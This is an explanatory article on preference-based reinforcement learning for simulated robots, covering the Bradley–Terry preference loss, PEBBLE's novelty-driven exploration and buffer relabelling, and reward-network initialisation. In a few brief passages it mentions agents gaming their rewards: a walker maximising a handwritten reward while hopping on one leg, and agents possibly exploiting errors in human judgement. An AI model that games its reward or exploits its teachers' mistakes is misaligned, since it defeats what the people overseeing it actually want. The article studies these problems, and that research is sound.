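# Preference-based reinforcement learning with few human labels: choosing queries, initialising networks, and the PEBBLE, SURF and few-shot methods

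## How an agent learns from comparisons, and where the labels go

Preference-based reinforcement learning trains an agent, such as a simulated robot, from people's judgements of its behaviour. A person watches two short clips of the agent and picks the better one. A neural network learns from many such choices to score behaviour, and the agent learns by trial and error to behave in ways that earn high scores. People don't have to write down what good behaviour consists of or be able to perform it, but they do have to compare clips, and much research has aimed to get the same behaviour from fewer comparisons.

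Preference-based reinforcement learning is part of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which is best known today for training language models. In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) treat it as the branch of RLHF that uses relative judgements, such as comparisons and rankings, but note that many authors use the two names interchangeably.

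### The reinforcement learning underneath

At each timestep in reinforcement learning, an agent receives a state, which describes its situation in an environment, and takes an action. The environment then returns a new state and a reward, which is a single number. The agent chooses actions using its policy, usually a neural network that takes in a state and outputs a probability distribution over actions. *DeepMind Control Suite* (Tassa, Doron and colleagues, 2018) includes a simple example called Cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. The agent receives 17 measurements of the body and sets six controls, and the reward is one tenth of its forward speed in metres per second, up to a maximum of 1.

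The agent's aim is a high return, the sum of all rewards from now on, with later ones counting for less:

$$R_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

The discount factor γ is slightly below 1. At γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts about 37% as much as an immediate one. A value function gives the expected return from a state under a given policy. A Q-function, Q(s, a), is a value function that gives the expected return after taking action a in state s and then following the policy. With an accurate Q-function, an agent can tell good actions from bad ones without trying each one.

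An on-policy algorithm updates the policy using experience that the current policy has just produced, then discards that experience. An off-policy algorithm keeps past experience in a replay buffer and trains on it repeatedly. Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018) point out in *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications* that even fairly simple tasks can take millions of steps, and that common on-policy methods need new samples for nearly every update. Off-policy learning needs much less experience but is harder to keep stable.

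Soft actor-critic, which the same group first described in *Soft Actor-Critic* (2018), is an off-policy method built for that stability. It trains a critic, which estimates the Q-function, and an actor, which is the policy. Both learn from past steps drawn at random from the replay buffer. For each step, the critic's estimate Q(s, a) moves towards the target r + γ(Q̄(s′, a′) − α log π(a′|s′)), where s′ is the next state, a′ is a fresh action from the current policy π, and Q̄ is a slowly changing copy of the critic that keeps the target steady. The actor then shifts probability towards actions that the critic rates highly. The term −α log π is a bonus for unpredictable actions that keeps the agent exploring, and α sets its weight. The reward r comes from the buffer, which becomes a problem if the reward function changes during training. Lee, Smith and Abbeel had to solve that problem in *PEBBLE*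 (2021) before they could use soft actor-critic with learned rewards.

### Reasons for learning the reward

Cheetah's reward function fits on one line, but most things people want from a robot need a more complicated one. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of scrambling an egg, where the designer would have to compute success from the robot's own sensors. *A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wirth, Akrour and colleagues, 2017) notes that designing a good reward function often takes a lot of task-specific knowledge, because the reward function affects the progress of learning as well as the end result. Some projects have resorted to extra hardware, such as thermal cameras to detect pouring.

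A handwritten reward can also have flaws that show up only when an agent maximises it. In the PEBBLE experiments, a simulated walker trained on such a reward reached the benchmark's maximum score while walking on one leg. The same kind of agent learned to walk on both legs after 200 human comparisons.

Demonstrations, the obvious alternative to comparisons, require someone who can do the task well, which is difficult when the machine has many joints and a body very unlike ours. Kaufmann and colleagues add that methods that learn from demonstrations struggle to outperform the demonstrator. People could instead give scores, but Christiano and colleagues found that people gave consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores. On robotics tasks, comparisons were also better training data than exact scores computed from the true reward, probably because the scale of those scores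 varies so much. On Atari games, neither was consistently better.

A choice between two clips gives at most one bit of information, so a teacher has to make hundreds of these choices. An agent may also learn to exploit errors in human judgement, just as it exploits errors in a reward formula.

### The loop, step by step

The agent's reward comes from a network called the reward model, which takes a state and an action and returns a number, r̂(s, a). Training alternates between improving this network and improving the policy.

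1. The agent acts under its current policy, and the program stores the states and actions.
2. The program cuts this experience into segments, short runs of consecutive states and actions. In the robotics tasks of Christiano and colleagues a segment lasted 1.5 seconds, or 15 to 60 timesteps depending on the task.
3. The program shows pairs of segments to a teacher as video clips. Each pair is a query, and the teacher's answer is a label: first better, second better, or equal. Christiano's teachers could also press "can't tell", in which case the program dropped the query.
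4. The reward model trains on the labels collected so far.
5. The policy trains by ordinary reinforcement learning, with r̂(s, a) in place of the environment's reward, and the agent goes back to acting.

Christiano and colleagues ran these processes in parallel. Later systems such as PEBBLE pause the agent at intervals for a feedback session. The teacher answers a batch of queries, and the reward model is retrained before the agent continues.

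Collecting all the labels at the start is simpler but works badly. As the policy improves, the agent reaches situations that the early labels don't cover, where the reward model's predictions are unreliable. When Christiano and colleagues collected every label at the beginning, some of their Pong agents learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, so rallies went on indefinitely.

### The preference predictor and its loss

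A label concerns two whole segments, while the reward model scores single steps. The Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for estimating scores from pairwise choices, connects the two. Write σ⁰ and σ¹ for the segments, and add up the predicted rewards over each. The probability that the teacher prefers σ¹ is then

$$P[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^0] = \frac{\exp \sum_t \hat r(s^1_t, a^1_t)}{\exp \sum_t \hat r(s^0_t, a^0_t) + \exp \sum_t \hat r(s^1_t, a^1_t)}$$

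This is the preference predictor. Its output depends only on the difference between the two sums, much as the expected result of a chess game depends on the difference between the players' Elo ratings.

Training adjusts the reward model so that these probabilities fit the labels. Let y(1) be 1 if the teacher preferred σ¹ and 0 if the teacher preferred σ⁰, let y(0) be the reverse, and let both be 0.5 for a tie. The cross-entropy loss for one label is

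$$L = -\,y(0)\log P[\sigma^0 \succ \sigma^1] \;-\; y(1)\log P[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^0]$$

Suppose the predicted rewards sum to 3.0 over the first segment and 2.0 over the second. The predictor then gives the first a probability of e³/(e³ + e²), or about 0.73, of being preferred. If the teacher prefers the first segment, the loss is −log 0.73, about 0.31. If the teacher prefers the second, the loss is −log 0.27, about 1.31. The gradient on the two sums is proportional to the error in the probability, so it is nearly three times as large when the teacher prefers the second segment (0.73 against 0.27). A tie would give a loss of 0.81 and move the sums closer together.

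Adding a constant to every predicted reward leaves all the preference probabilities unchanged when the segments are equally long, so no number of labels can determine that constant. Christiano and colleagues therefore normalised the rewards before the policy used them. Each label also constrains only the segments' total rewards, so the network has to learn from many labels together which of a segment's sixty steps made it preferable.

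Under the formula, the chance of a wrong answer approaches zero as the gap between the segments grows. This is unrealistic, because people sometimes press the wrong key even when the choice is obvious. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that one answer in ten is random. In the example, this changes 0.73 only to 0.71, but it caps the loss from any single label at about 3, so one slip on an easy pair cannot dominate training.

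### From ranked demonstrations to deep networks

Kaufmann and colleagues date preference-based reinforcement learning to 2011, when two groups introduced it independently. *Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Fürnkranz et al., 2012) soon gave it a formal framework. The early systems were small. *APRIL* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2012), for example, was motivated by robot swarms, where the desired behaviour belongs to the swarm and nobody can say what a single robot's reward should be. The agent showed one complete demonstration at a time, and an expert ranked it against the best so far. In place of a reward model, the system used a linear function of how long the agent spent in each kind of situation. It learned a competent policy from a couple of dozen rankings on two test problems, mountain car and a simulated cancer treatment.

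In *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries*, Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli shortened the demonstrations to snippets, ten steps long in most of their tasks, reasoning that an expert can judge a short pair more easily. They also showed that learning could take substantially fewer answers when queries were chosen carefully rather than at random. Both snippets in a pair had to begin in the same state, which requires a simulator that can start in any chosen state. The expert who compared the snippets was simulated by a program.

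Christiano and colleagues kept the short clips, dropped the common starting state and used deep networks for both the policy and the reward. They estimated that they gathered about a hundred times as many comparisons as Akrour's group but used less than ten times as much human time, because each clip was short. They tested the method on eight simulated robotics tasks and seven Atari games, with the true reward hidden from the agent. Contractors given a sentence or two of instructions answered most of the queries, typically in three to five seconds each.

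On the robotics tasks, 700 human labels brought the agent close to what ordinary reinforcement learning achieved with the true reward. Human labels were between half as useful and just as useful as perfect ones, except on Ant, a four-legged robot, where they were more useful. This was apparently because the contractors were told to favour clips in which the robot stood upright, which made the task easier to learn. Atari was harder. With 5,500 human labels, the agent made real progress on most games, but it never learned to beat the first level of Qbert, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing. The system could also learn behaviours that have no standard reward. For example, the researchers trained a one-legged robot to do backflips with 900 queries and less than an hour of their time. Each curve for human labels comes from a single run, so these counts show that such results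 are possible but may not be typical.

Christiano and colleagues used on-policy learners, with trust region policy optimisation for the robots and advantage actor-critic for Atari. They preferred such methods because the reward model keeps changing, and a learner that uses only fresh experience never trains on out-of-date rewards. On-policy learners need a great deal of experience, however, and the PEBBLE paper later argued that they also need more labels, since a longer training run needs supervision for longer.

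Christiano and colleagues estimated that the computing for an Atari run cost about $25 and that 5,000 labels cost about $36 at the minimum wage. They concluded that further savings would bring diminishing returns. That is fair for a single run with unskilled teachers, but less persuasive for a task that only a specialist can judge, or for a robot that has to learn one new task after another.

### Test beds and scripted teachers

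Most later experiments take their tasks from two collections. The first, the DeepMind Control Suite, simulates the physics of moving bodies such as Cheetah and Walker. Walker is a two-legged figure whose reward combines an upright torso, torso height and forward speed. In nearly all of the suite's tasks, rewards lie between 0 and 1 and evaluation episodes last 1,000 steps, so returns range from 0 to 1,000 and are easy to compare across tasks. Some of the tasks have become too easy to be informative. *V-Simba* (2026) evaluates only on 18 medium and hard tasks.

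The other collection is *Meta-World* (Yu, Quillen and colleagues, 2019), which has 50 table-top tasks for one simulated robot arm, such as opening a drawer or pushing a block. In every task the agent receives 39 numbers and controls the hand's movement and grip. Researchers usually report the success rate. The collection is still used, for example in *METTA* (2026), but *Meta-World+* (McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues, 2025) found that its reward functions had at some point changed without documentation, so older results need to be read with care. On one set of ten tasks, the same learning method succeeded 26% of the time with the old rewards and 74% with the new.

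Such a change matters doubly for preference-based methods, because in most studies the labels come from the same reward function. A program called a scripted teacher adds up the true reward over each of the two segments and prefers the one with the larger sum. The agent sees only the answer. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark for preference-based learning, explains that testing algorithms on real people is prohibitively slow. Testing four methods on six tasks, with ten runs each and 1,000 labels per run, would take 240,000 answers, or about 270 hours at four seconds each. A scripted teacher answers at once, and because the true reward is known, researchers can measure exactly how well the agent did. B-Pref divides the agent's return by that of an agent trained on the true reward, so a score of 1 means the two did equally well.

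People are less consistent than a scripted labeller, and they get tired. A count of scripted labels therefore estimates the human effort needed if every answer were ideal, and the Ant result shows that this estimate can be too high or too low.

### What determines how many labels a run needs

A training run's label budget is the total number of queries the teacher will answer, and label efficiency is how good the final behaviour is for a given budget. Christiano's system already involved all the decisions that label efficiency depends on, mostly in rough first versions.

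One factor in label use is how the networks are initialised. In the robotics tasks, a quarter of the labels, or 175 out of 700, were for clips from a randomly initialised policy, before the robot had learned anything.

To choose which pairs to show the teacher, Christiano and colleagues drew ten times as many candidates as they showed. They trained three reward models (an ensemble) on different samples of the labels and selected the pairs on which the models' predictions differed most. On some tasks this did worse than picking pairs at random.

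How answers are collected also matters. Longer clips were more informative per clip but less so per frame, while raters spent time just working out what was happening in very short ones. Timing also had an effect, as progress on one task became irregular when a contractor departed from the usual labelling schedule.

Finally, a label can stay useful long after the teacher gives it, because the reward model can train on it many times and each improvement to the model changes the reward for all the unlabelled experience. Christiano's Atari system limited this reuse by training on only the latest 3,000 labels, so that new ones would have enough influence. By the end of a run with 5,500 labels, it had stopped using nearly half of them.

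## Starting the agent: exploration before feedback and relabelling in PEBBLE

A simulated robot with a randomly initialised policy twitches and falls over in much the same way in every episode. A teacher who watches two clips of this behaviour has no good reason to prefer either, so the first labels provide almost no information about the task. Lee and colleagues point out that such an agent uses many queries before it makes visible progress. Earlier researchers avoided this problem by starting from demonstrations.

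PEBBLE lets the agent explore on its own before the teacher gives any feedback, so that the first clips show varied behaviour. It also replaces the on-policy learner with soft actor-critic and updates the rewards in the replay buffer whenever the reward model changes.

### The algorithm in order

1. For the first 10,000 steps the agent has no task. It earns reward only for reaching unfamiliar states, and every step goes into the replay buffer.
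2. In a feedback session, the teacher answers a batch of queries and the reward model trains on all the labels collected so far.
3. The program relabels the buffer: it runs every stored step through the updated reward model and overwrites the old reward.
4. The agent acts and trains by soft actor-critic until the next session is due.

Steps 2 to 4 repeat until the label budget runs out, after which the agent carries on training with the final reward model.

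### A reward for novelty

During the exploration stage the agent needs a reward that is high when it visits many different states. Lee and colleagues start from the entropy of the states it visits:

$$\mathcal{H}(s) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{s \sim p(s)}\left[\log p(s)\right]$$

Here p(s) is the density of visits around state s. Entropy is low when the agent keeps returning to a few states and rises as it spreads its visits more widely. Computing p(s) directly is infeasible for a robot whose state consists of dozens of measurements, but the distances between visited states give an estimate of it.

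Take N visited states, each a list of q measurements, and let $s_i^k$ be the k-th nearest neighbour of $s_i$. A ball around $s_i$ that just reaches this neighbour holds about k of the N states, so the density there is roughly k divided by N times the ball's volume. The volume grows with the distance to the power q. Taking logarithms and averaging over all the states gives

$$\hat{\mathcal{H}}(s) = \frac{q}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \lVert s_i - s_i^k \rVert + \text{constant}$$

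The constant and the factor q don't depend on where the agent goes. Lee and colleagues drop them and pay the agent for each state's own contribution to the sum:

$$r^{\text{int}}(s_t) = \log \lVert s_t - s_t^k \rVert$$

Suppose the state is a position along a track and k is 2. The buffer holds the positions 0.0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 2.0. The second-nearest neighbour of 0.1 is 0.1 away, so its reward is log 0.1, or −2.30. The second-nearest neighbour of 2.0 is 1.8 away, so its reward is log 1.8, or 0.59, and the policy shifts towards the far end of the track. If the agent then also visits 1.9 and 2.1, the state 2.0 has two neighbours at a distance of 0.1 and its reward drops to −2.30, so the agent has to go somewhere else to get a higher reward.

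In the experiments, Lee and colleagues measured these distances against every state in the buffer and divided the reward by a running estimate of its standard deviation. The 10,000 steps required no labels, and all the learning curves include them.

### Reward networks and feedback sessions

The reward model is an ensemble of three networks, each with three layers of 256 units. A tanh function at the output keeps every predicted reward between −1 and 1, which limits how far the rewards can drift in ways the labels don't determine. *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL* (Hejna and Sadigh, 2022) reports that the released code stops training in each session after a set number of passes, or earlier if the networks reproduce 97% of the labels.

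The sessions are frequent and short on the manipulation tasks, and rarer on the locomotion tasks:

| Tasks | Steps per segment | Steps between sessions | Queries per session | Label budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, Cheetah | 50 | 20,000 | 40, 70 or 140 | 400, 700 or 1,400 |
| Quadruped | 50 | 20,000 | 20, 35 or 70 | 400, 700 or 1,400 |
| Drawer Close, Window Open, Door Open, Button Press | 10 | 2,400 | 64 | 2,500 to 10,000 |
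| Sweep Into, Drawer Open | 10 | 4,800 | 128 | 25,000 or 50,000 |

So on Walker the teacher finishes after ten sessions, or about 200,000 steps. The timetable doesn't seem to matter much. In *B-Pref*, Lee and colleagues kept the total amount of feedback fixed, made the first sessions twice or half as large, and found no big gain on most tasks.

### Stale rewards and relabelling

In ordinary reinforcement learning the rewards in the buffer stay correct, but here each one was computed by whichever reward model existed when the agent acted, so old rewards can mislead the critic once the model changes. Suppose, for example, that a robot can either lunge or step, and either action ends the episode, so the critic only has to learn the average reward of each. An early reward model, trained on a handful of labels, gives a lunge 0.8 and a step 0.2. The agent lunges three times and steps once. The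 teacher then prefers stepping in several queries, and the updated model gives a lunge −0.5 and a step 0.6. The agent tries each action once more.

| Action | Reward when stored | Reward after relabelling |
|---|---|---|
| Lunge | 0.8 | −0.5 |
| Lunge | 0.8 | −0.5 |
| Lunge | 0.8 | −0.5 |
| Step | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Lunge (after the update) | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Step (after the update) | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| **Average for lunging** | **0.475** | **−0.5** |
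| **Average for stepping** | **0.4** | **0.6** |

With the stored rewards, the critic still rates lunging above stepping, so the policy keeps lunging even though the teacher prefers stepping and the reward model has learned this. Relabelling the rewards makes the critic's estimates match the current reward model at once, and the four old steps become useful evidence.

One more lunge would be enough to correct the ranking in a buffer this small, but a real buffer takes far longer. On Walker, with a session every 20,000 steps, an agent that has taken 200,000 steps would, without relabelling, have at most a tenth of its experience scored by the latest model. The rest would keep the rewards of earlier models, except for the first 10,000 steps, which would keep novelty rewards unrelated to walking. Relabelling lets the agent learn the task even from those exploratory steps, a benefit that an on-policy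 learner doesn't get.

Relabelling takes computing time but no extra time from the teacher. Hejna and Sadigh use a variant that computes rewards only for each batch of steps as it is needed for training, so the learner also never trains on out-of-date rewards. Neither version can correct the reward model itself. If the model gives the wrong reward to some kind of behaviour, relabelling spreads the error through the whole buffer.

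### Results with a scripted teacher

Lee and colleagues compared PEBBLE with Preference PPO, their re-implementation of Christiano's system using a newer on-policy learner, proximal policy optimisation (PPO). A scripted teacher answered all the queries, and each result averages ten runs. Soft actor-critic and PPO perform differently even with the true reward, so the fair comparison for each method is with its own learner trained on that reward.

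The locomotion tasks were Cheetah, Walker and Quadruped, a four-legged robot that has to walk. PEBBLE used 400, 700 or 1,400 labels, and Preference PPO used 1,400 or 2,100. With 1,400 labels, PEBBLE performed as well as soft actor-critic with the true reward, while Preference PPO did not match PPO.

On six manipulation tasks from Meta-World, PEBBLE again matched soft actor-critic and beat Preference PPO, which had at least comparable numbers of labels. The label budgets were much larger, from 2,500 to 50,000. At four seconds an answer, 50,000 labels would take a person about 56 hours. The reward for these harder tasks can be learned from comparisons, but needing so many labels makes this an impractical way to teach a robot to open a drawer.

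PEBBLE differs from Preference PPO in its exploration stage, its off-policy learner, and its rule for choosing queries. To separate the effects of the first two, Lee and colleagues added relabelling and exploration in turn on Quadruped with 1,400 labels. Relabelling brought a large improvement. Adding exploration made the agent learn faster and reach a higher final return. They attribute this to the teacher seeing more varied behaviour, which leads to a better reward model. In the same setting, the agent learned more from labels on long segments than from labels on single steps.

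Their explanation is plausible, but an agent that has explored also starts with a more active policy and a fuller buffer, and both could help even if the labels were no better. Preference PPO cannot reuse the exploratory steps, yet it improved on Quadruped and Walker when Lee and colleagues gave it the same exploration stage. The gain therefore doesn't depend on the fuller buffer, but it could still come from the more active policy.

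*B-Pref* better isolates the learner's contribution. Lee and colleagues gave every method an exploration stage, including the baselines trained on the true reward, and used the same rule for choosing queries. Preference PPO had 32,000 exploratory steps and PEBBLE had 10,000. PEBBLE still did better in most settings, with the largest gaps on manipulation tasks. Much of its advantage must therefore come from off-policy learning on a relabelled buffer.

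### Trials with people

Lee and colleagues also taught several behaviours by labelling one-second clips by hand, which took at most an hour per behaviour. A hopper, a one-legged robot, learned to do a backflip from 50 labels, while Christiano's group had needed 900 for a similar behaviour. A cart learned to swing a pole round from another 50, and the quadruped learned to wave a front leg from 200. The trainers could choose which leg it waved or which way the pole went round. The two-legged walk that corrected the benchmark's one-legged solution also took 200 labels.

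The numbers are striking, but the trainers were the researchers themselves, who knew how the method worked and had a clear idea of the movement they wanted. The results are pictures of trained agents, with no success rate over repeated attempts.

A later trial suggests how much the trainer matters. Cheng, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RIME*, asked five students with no background in robotics to teach the hopper a backflip. The students knew only the goal, and gave 100 labels in sessions of ten. Nearly 40% of their answers disagreed with an expert's handwritten reward for backflips, though some of these may not have been mistakes, since the reward is only one expert's formula. PEBBLE did not do well with these labels, even though there were twice as many as Lee and colleagues had used. RIME, which builds on PEBBLE but filters out or reverses suspicious labels, learned much more from them,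 and its agent managed consecutive backflips.

### The switch from novelty to learned rewards

Cheng and colleagues also found that the agent can lose much of what it gained by exploring when PEBBLE switches to learning from the reward model. PEBBLE keeps the exploratory policy but discards the critic, which had learned to predict novelty. The new critic starts from random weights and learns from a reward model trained on only a few labels, so its early estimates are poor and make the policy worse. On Walker and Quadruped, performance dropped sharply after the switch when 30% of the labels were wrong.

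Their remedy is to train the reward model during exploration too, before it has any labels, to predict the novelty reward. They first rescale that reward to fit the tanh output:

$$r^{\text{int}}_{\text{norm}} = \text{clip}\left(\frac{r^{\text{int}} - \bar r}{3\sigma_r},\; -1+\delta,\; 1-\delta\right)$$

Here r̄ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the novelty rewards, and δ is a small positive number. When the teacher starts labelling, the policy, the critic and the reward model are consistent with one another, so the program can keep all three. Training on the labels then shifts the reward model from rewarding novelty towards rewarding task performance.

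On Walker, with 10% of the labels wrong, the full method reached an average return of 909 with this warm start and 688 without it. With 30% wrong, the returns were 741 and 457. Each figure averages five runs, with standard deviations between 130 and 190, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The warm start made less difference on the Button Press task, which had 20 times as many labels, apparently because a large supply of labels lets the agent recover from a bad switch without it.

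### Where novelty is a poor guide

For a walking robot, a wide range of body positions and speeds is close to what the teacher needs to see. But a robot arm can keep finding new states for a long time by waving in empty air. To produce a clip worth judging, it may have to reach a handle and then pull it, and very few possible states involve either. The distance formula makes this worse because it treats all measurements alike, so sweeping the hand across the table earns far more reward than opening a drawer by a centimetre.

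Hejna and Sadigh report that exploration before feedback gave no large improvement on Meta-World. They explain that an agent can quickly cover enough of the state space in locomotion, but not in long tasks that depend on particular objects. They therefore left this stage out of all their experiments, so any comparison with PEBBLE in their paper uses a version without its first stage. Their explanation fits Lee and colleagues' evidence, because the experiment that isolated the benefit of exploration used a walking robot.

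One response is to keep exploring after the labels start to arrive and to let the labels steer. Liang, Shu and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Uncertainty for Exploration in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, add a bonus to PEBBLE's learned reward:

$$r_{\text{total}} = \hat r_{\text{mean}} + \beta_t\, \hat r_{\text{std}}$$

The two terms are the mean and the standard deviation of the three reward networks' outputs for a given state and action. The networks differ most on behaviour that the labels barely cover, so the bonus encourages the agent to explore it. The bonus's weight β shrinks as training goes on. On Meta-World this worked better than a continuing bonus for state entropy. With 2,500 labels on Door Unlock, the success rate rose from 64% for plain PEBBLE to 80% with the uncertainty bonus. This comparison is weak evidence because the standard deviation of the success rate over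 five runs was at least 40 percentage points in both cases, but most of the other comparisons also favoured the uncertainty bonus.

*SENIOR* (Ni, Lu and colleagues, 2025) steers exploration more directly, by giving a bonus for hand positions that are common in the behaviour people prefer but rare in the agent's recent experience. All the methods it compared began with PEBBLE's exploration stage, which made the test of the new bonus fairer. Over six Meta-World tasks, the average success rate after a million steps was 53% for PEBBLE, 60% for Liang's method and 86% for SENIOR. SENIOR also adds a new rule for choosing queries, so the bonus accounts for only part of its improvement over PEBBLE.

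Mu, Luan and colleagues (2024), in *S-EPOA*, object to something else. An agent that maximises state entropy may cover a lot of ground within every clip, and the clips can still look alike to a teacher. They train a policy with an extra input z, which selects a skill, and reward it with

$$r^{\text{int}} = \log q(s \mid z) - \log p(s)$$

The first part uses q, a learned model of the states each skill visits, and is high when a state is typical of the current skill. The second part is the familiar reward for novelty. The agent therefore learns several distinct ways of moving, and the program can show the teacher clips of different skills.

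Mu and colleagues found that this stage helped considerably on a running quadruped, with either of two rules for choosing queries. But the agent in the comparison runs had no exploration stage, so the experiment confirms that exploring before feedback is useful, not that skills are a better basis for exploration than plain entropy. Their complete method beat PEBBLE on most tasks, but it also changed how queries were chosen and how the reward model was trained.

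### Current use

Despite these criticisms, PEBBLE's exploration stage is still a common way to begin training. *Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences* (2025) uses it with Preference PPO to train a drone controller. *PB²* (2025) trains a population of policies, each of which first explores to maximise state entropy. *LEMUR* (2026), which learns several objectives from several teachers, uses the same logarithm of the nearest-neighbour distance to avoid uninformative first queries.

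The exploration stage is useful even when labels are easy to obtain. In *Beyond Pairwise Feedback*, Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs (2026) replace the human teacher with a vision-language model that ranks images of a simulated robot arm. Their agent makes one attempt at the task between rounds of feedback, so without prior exploration the first query could draw on only about one attempt. They keep the exploration stage for that reason but acknowledge that it conflicts with their longer-term aim of training physical robots. Exploring without feedback does no harm in a simulator, but a physical arm that seeks novelty this way may do things its owner would not want.

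*UBP2* (2026) explores while collecting feedback, instead of gathering experience in advance. The agent learns a model of how its environment responds to actions while it learns the reward, both from scratch, and uses its uncertainty to decide where to explore.

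## Starting weights for the reward network: random ensembles, self-supervised training and demonstrations

Researchers use "initialisation" to mean the policy's starting weights, the experience already in the replay buffer, or the reward network's starting weights. PEBBLE's exploration stage improves the policy and the buffer, but the reward network still has random weights when the first labels arrive. Its starting weights matter because a few dozen labels cannot determine the values of more than 100,000 weights.

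### Many reward functions fit a few labels

Suppose the reward model for a walking robot has only two weights:

$$\hat r = w_1 \times \text{speed} + w_2 \times \text{height}$$

The teacher compares two clips in which the robot's torso is equally high and prefers the one where the robot moves faster. Height cancels out of the difference between the two summed rewards, so training raises the speed weight w₁ and leaves the height weight w₂ unchanged. A model whose w₂ started at 0.5 rewards the agent for standing tall, while one whose w₂ started at −0.5 rewards it for crouching, even though both fit the label equally well. In a neural network, each label changes many weights at once, so a label about speed also changes the scores for height, in a direction that depends on the starting weights.

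Verma and Kambhampati (2023), in *Data Driven Reward Initialization for Preference based Reinforcement Learning*, plotted this effect on small grids where the agent had to reach the bottom-right corner. The usual random schemes spread the weights evenly, but the resulting rewards were patchy, with peaks at arbitrary squares. An agent whose initial rewards happened to point towards the goal did much better than one whose rewards pointed elsewhere. Their remedy uses the states that the agent visits while exploring. Before the first label, they train the network to give all of these states the same reward ε, by minimising

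$$L = \sum_{s} \lVert \hat r(s) - \varepsilon \rVert$$

With ε = 0.4, agents on a 7 × 7 grid earned higher returns than with two standard random initialisation schemes, and their returns varied less from run to run. Setting all the weights to zero gave equally consistent but poor returns, probably because a network of zeros gets no useful gradient from the preference loss.

There is little controlled evidence on random starting weights. This experiment covers two toy grids, with three runs on the smaller one. Studies of simulated robots usually report the spread of results across random seeds, but a new seed also changes the policy's weights and the agent's exploration, so the spread doesn't show how much of it comes from the reward network.

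Cheng and colleagues come closer to a test on robots with their warm start, which trains the reward network to predict novelty before any labels arrive. They added it to PEBBLE without their filters for wrong labels. The average return on Walker rose from 749 to 821 with 10% of the labels wrong, and from 431 to 483 with 30% wrong. Success on Button Press barely changed. All of these differences are smaller than one standard deviation over five runs. The warm start also keeps the critic, so even a clear gain might not come from the reward weights alone.

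A simpler precaution is to train the reward model before the agent starts following it. In their Atari experiments, Christiano and colleagues first trained the reward model for 200 passes over the initial labels, because an agent that follows random rewards may settle on a bad policy and never recover.

*Residual Reward Models* (2025) starts from a reward function that somebody already has, such as a rough handwritten one, and learns only a correction to it:

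$$\hat r(s,a) = r^0(s,a) + r'(s,a)$$

The network for the correction r′ receives the prior reward r⁰ as an extra input and learns from the labels through the usual preference predictor. If the correction starts near zero, the agent follows the prior reward until training on the labels changes the correction. The starting weights can also come from earlier tasks, through meta-learning, or from a language model when the task is to judge text.

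### Why the members of an ensemble must start apart

Dependence on the starting weights is a drawback in a single reward model, but it makes an ensemble useful. Suppose training has brought w₁ to 1.5 in both models from the example, while w₂ is still 0.5 in one and −0.5 in the other. In a new pair of clips, the robot moves at the same speed, but its summed height is 2 units greater in the first clip. One model gives the first clip a 73% chance of being preferred, and the other gives it 27%. This disagreement indicates that a teacher's label for the pair could be useful. If both models had started with the same weights and trained in the same way on the same labels, they would agree about every pair, including pairs unlike any the teacher had judged.

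Christiano and colleagues used bootstrapping as a second source of variety. They trained each network on its own set of labels, drawn at random with replacement from those collected so far. Any given label is missing from about 37% of such sets, so the networks differ where a prediction depends on a few labels. In the example, no label concerns height, so only different starting weights, not resampling, can make the models disagree about it. Christiano and colleagues also penalised large weights to prevent overfitting. In the example, such a penalty pulls w₂ towards zero in both models, which makes each one less arbitrary but also reduces their disagreement.

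The networks can also differ in scale, because a label shows which segment is better but not by how much. If one network's rewards are ten times as large as another's, it dominates the average that the agent learns from. Christiano and colleagues prevented this by normalising each network's output before averaging. PEBBLE's tanh bound also keeps any one network from dominating. A network can still be overconfident, though, because its total rewards for two 50-step segments can differ by as much as 100.

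Christiano's group compared an ensemble with a single reward model, but they also chose queries at random in the single-model runs, so it is hard to tell how much the variety among the ensemble's models helps.

### Continuing from the current weights or starting again

At each feedback session, the program can either continue training the reward network from its current weights or draw new random weights and train on all the labels. In PEBBLE, Lee and colleagues initialise the network once and continue training it at each session.

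Continuing to train the same network gives early labels more influence. Over ten equal sessions, with the same number of passes through the data in each, the network trains on the first session's labels ten times as often as on the last session's. The early labels also describe the least competent behaviour, and a network that has fitted them too closely may be slow to learn from later ones.

There is evidence from other parts of reinforcement learning that this can happen. *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2022) found that agents tend to overfit their early experience and then ignore useful later evidence. Periodically resetting part of the agent consistently improved performance on Atari and the DeepMind Control Suite. *Mind the Model, Not the Agent* (2023) applies resets to a world model, a network that predicts how the environment will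 respond to actions. This is a closer parallel because world models and reward models both learn by supervised training on a growing dataset.

Neither paper tests reward networks, for which the balance of benefit and risk may well differ. After a reset, an agent or a world model can relearn most of what it needs from many thousands of stored steps, but a reward network may have only 50 labels. In the two-weight example, resetting draws a new w₂, so a reward for standing tall can become a penalty from one session to the next. Relabelling then spreads the change through the whole buffer, and the critic has to unlearn its old estimates. Resetting is therefore riskiest when labels are scarce, although averaging over an ensemble reduces the change. PoLiCER, a method for choosing queries that suit the current policy, includes a rule for resets.

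### Training the reward network on unlabelled steps

Before the teacher gives any labels, the replay buffer holds thousands of steps from the exploration stage. These steps show what each action does, though not what the teacher wants. Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024), in *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards*, use them to train most of the reward network. Their method, REED, is based on the idea that people judge outcomes, so two actions with the same outcome should get similar rewards.

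For each stored step, one small network encodes the state s, another encodes the action a, and a third combines the two codes into a vector z. One linear layer predicts the code of the next state from z, and another computes the reward from z. Predicting the next state requires no human labels and trains the networks that produce z on every step the agent has taken, so less has to be learned from the labels.

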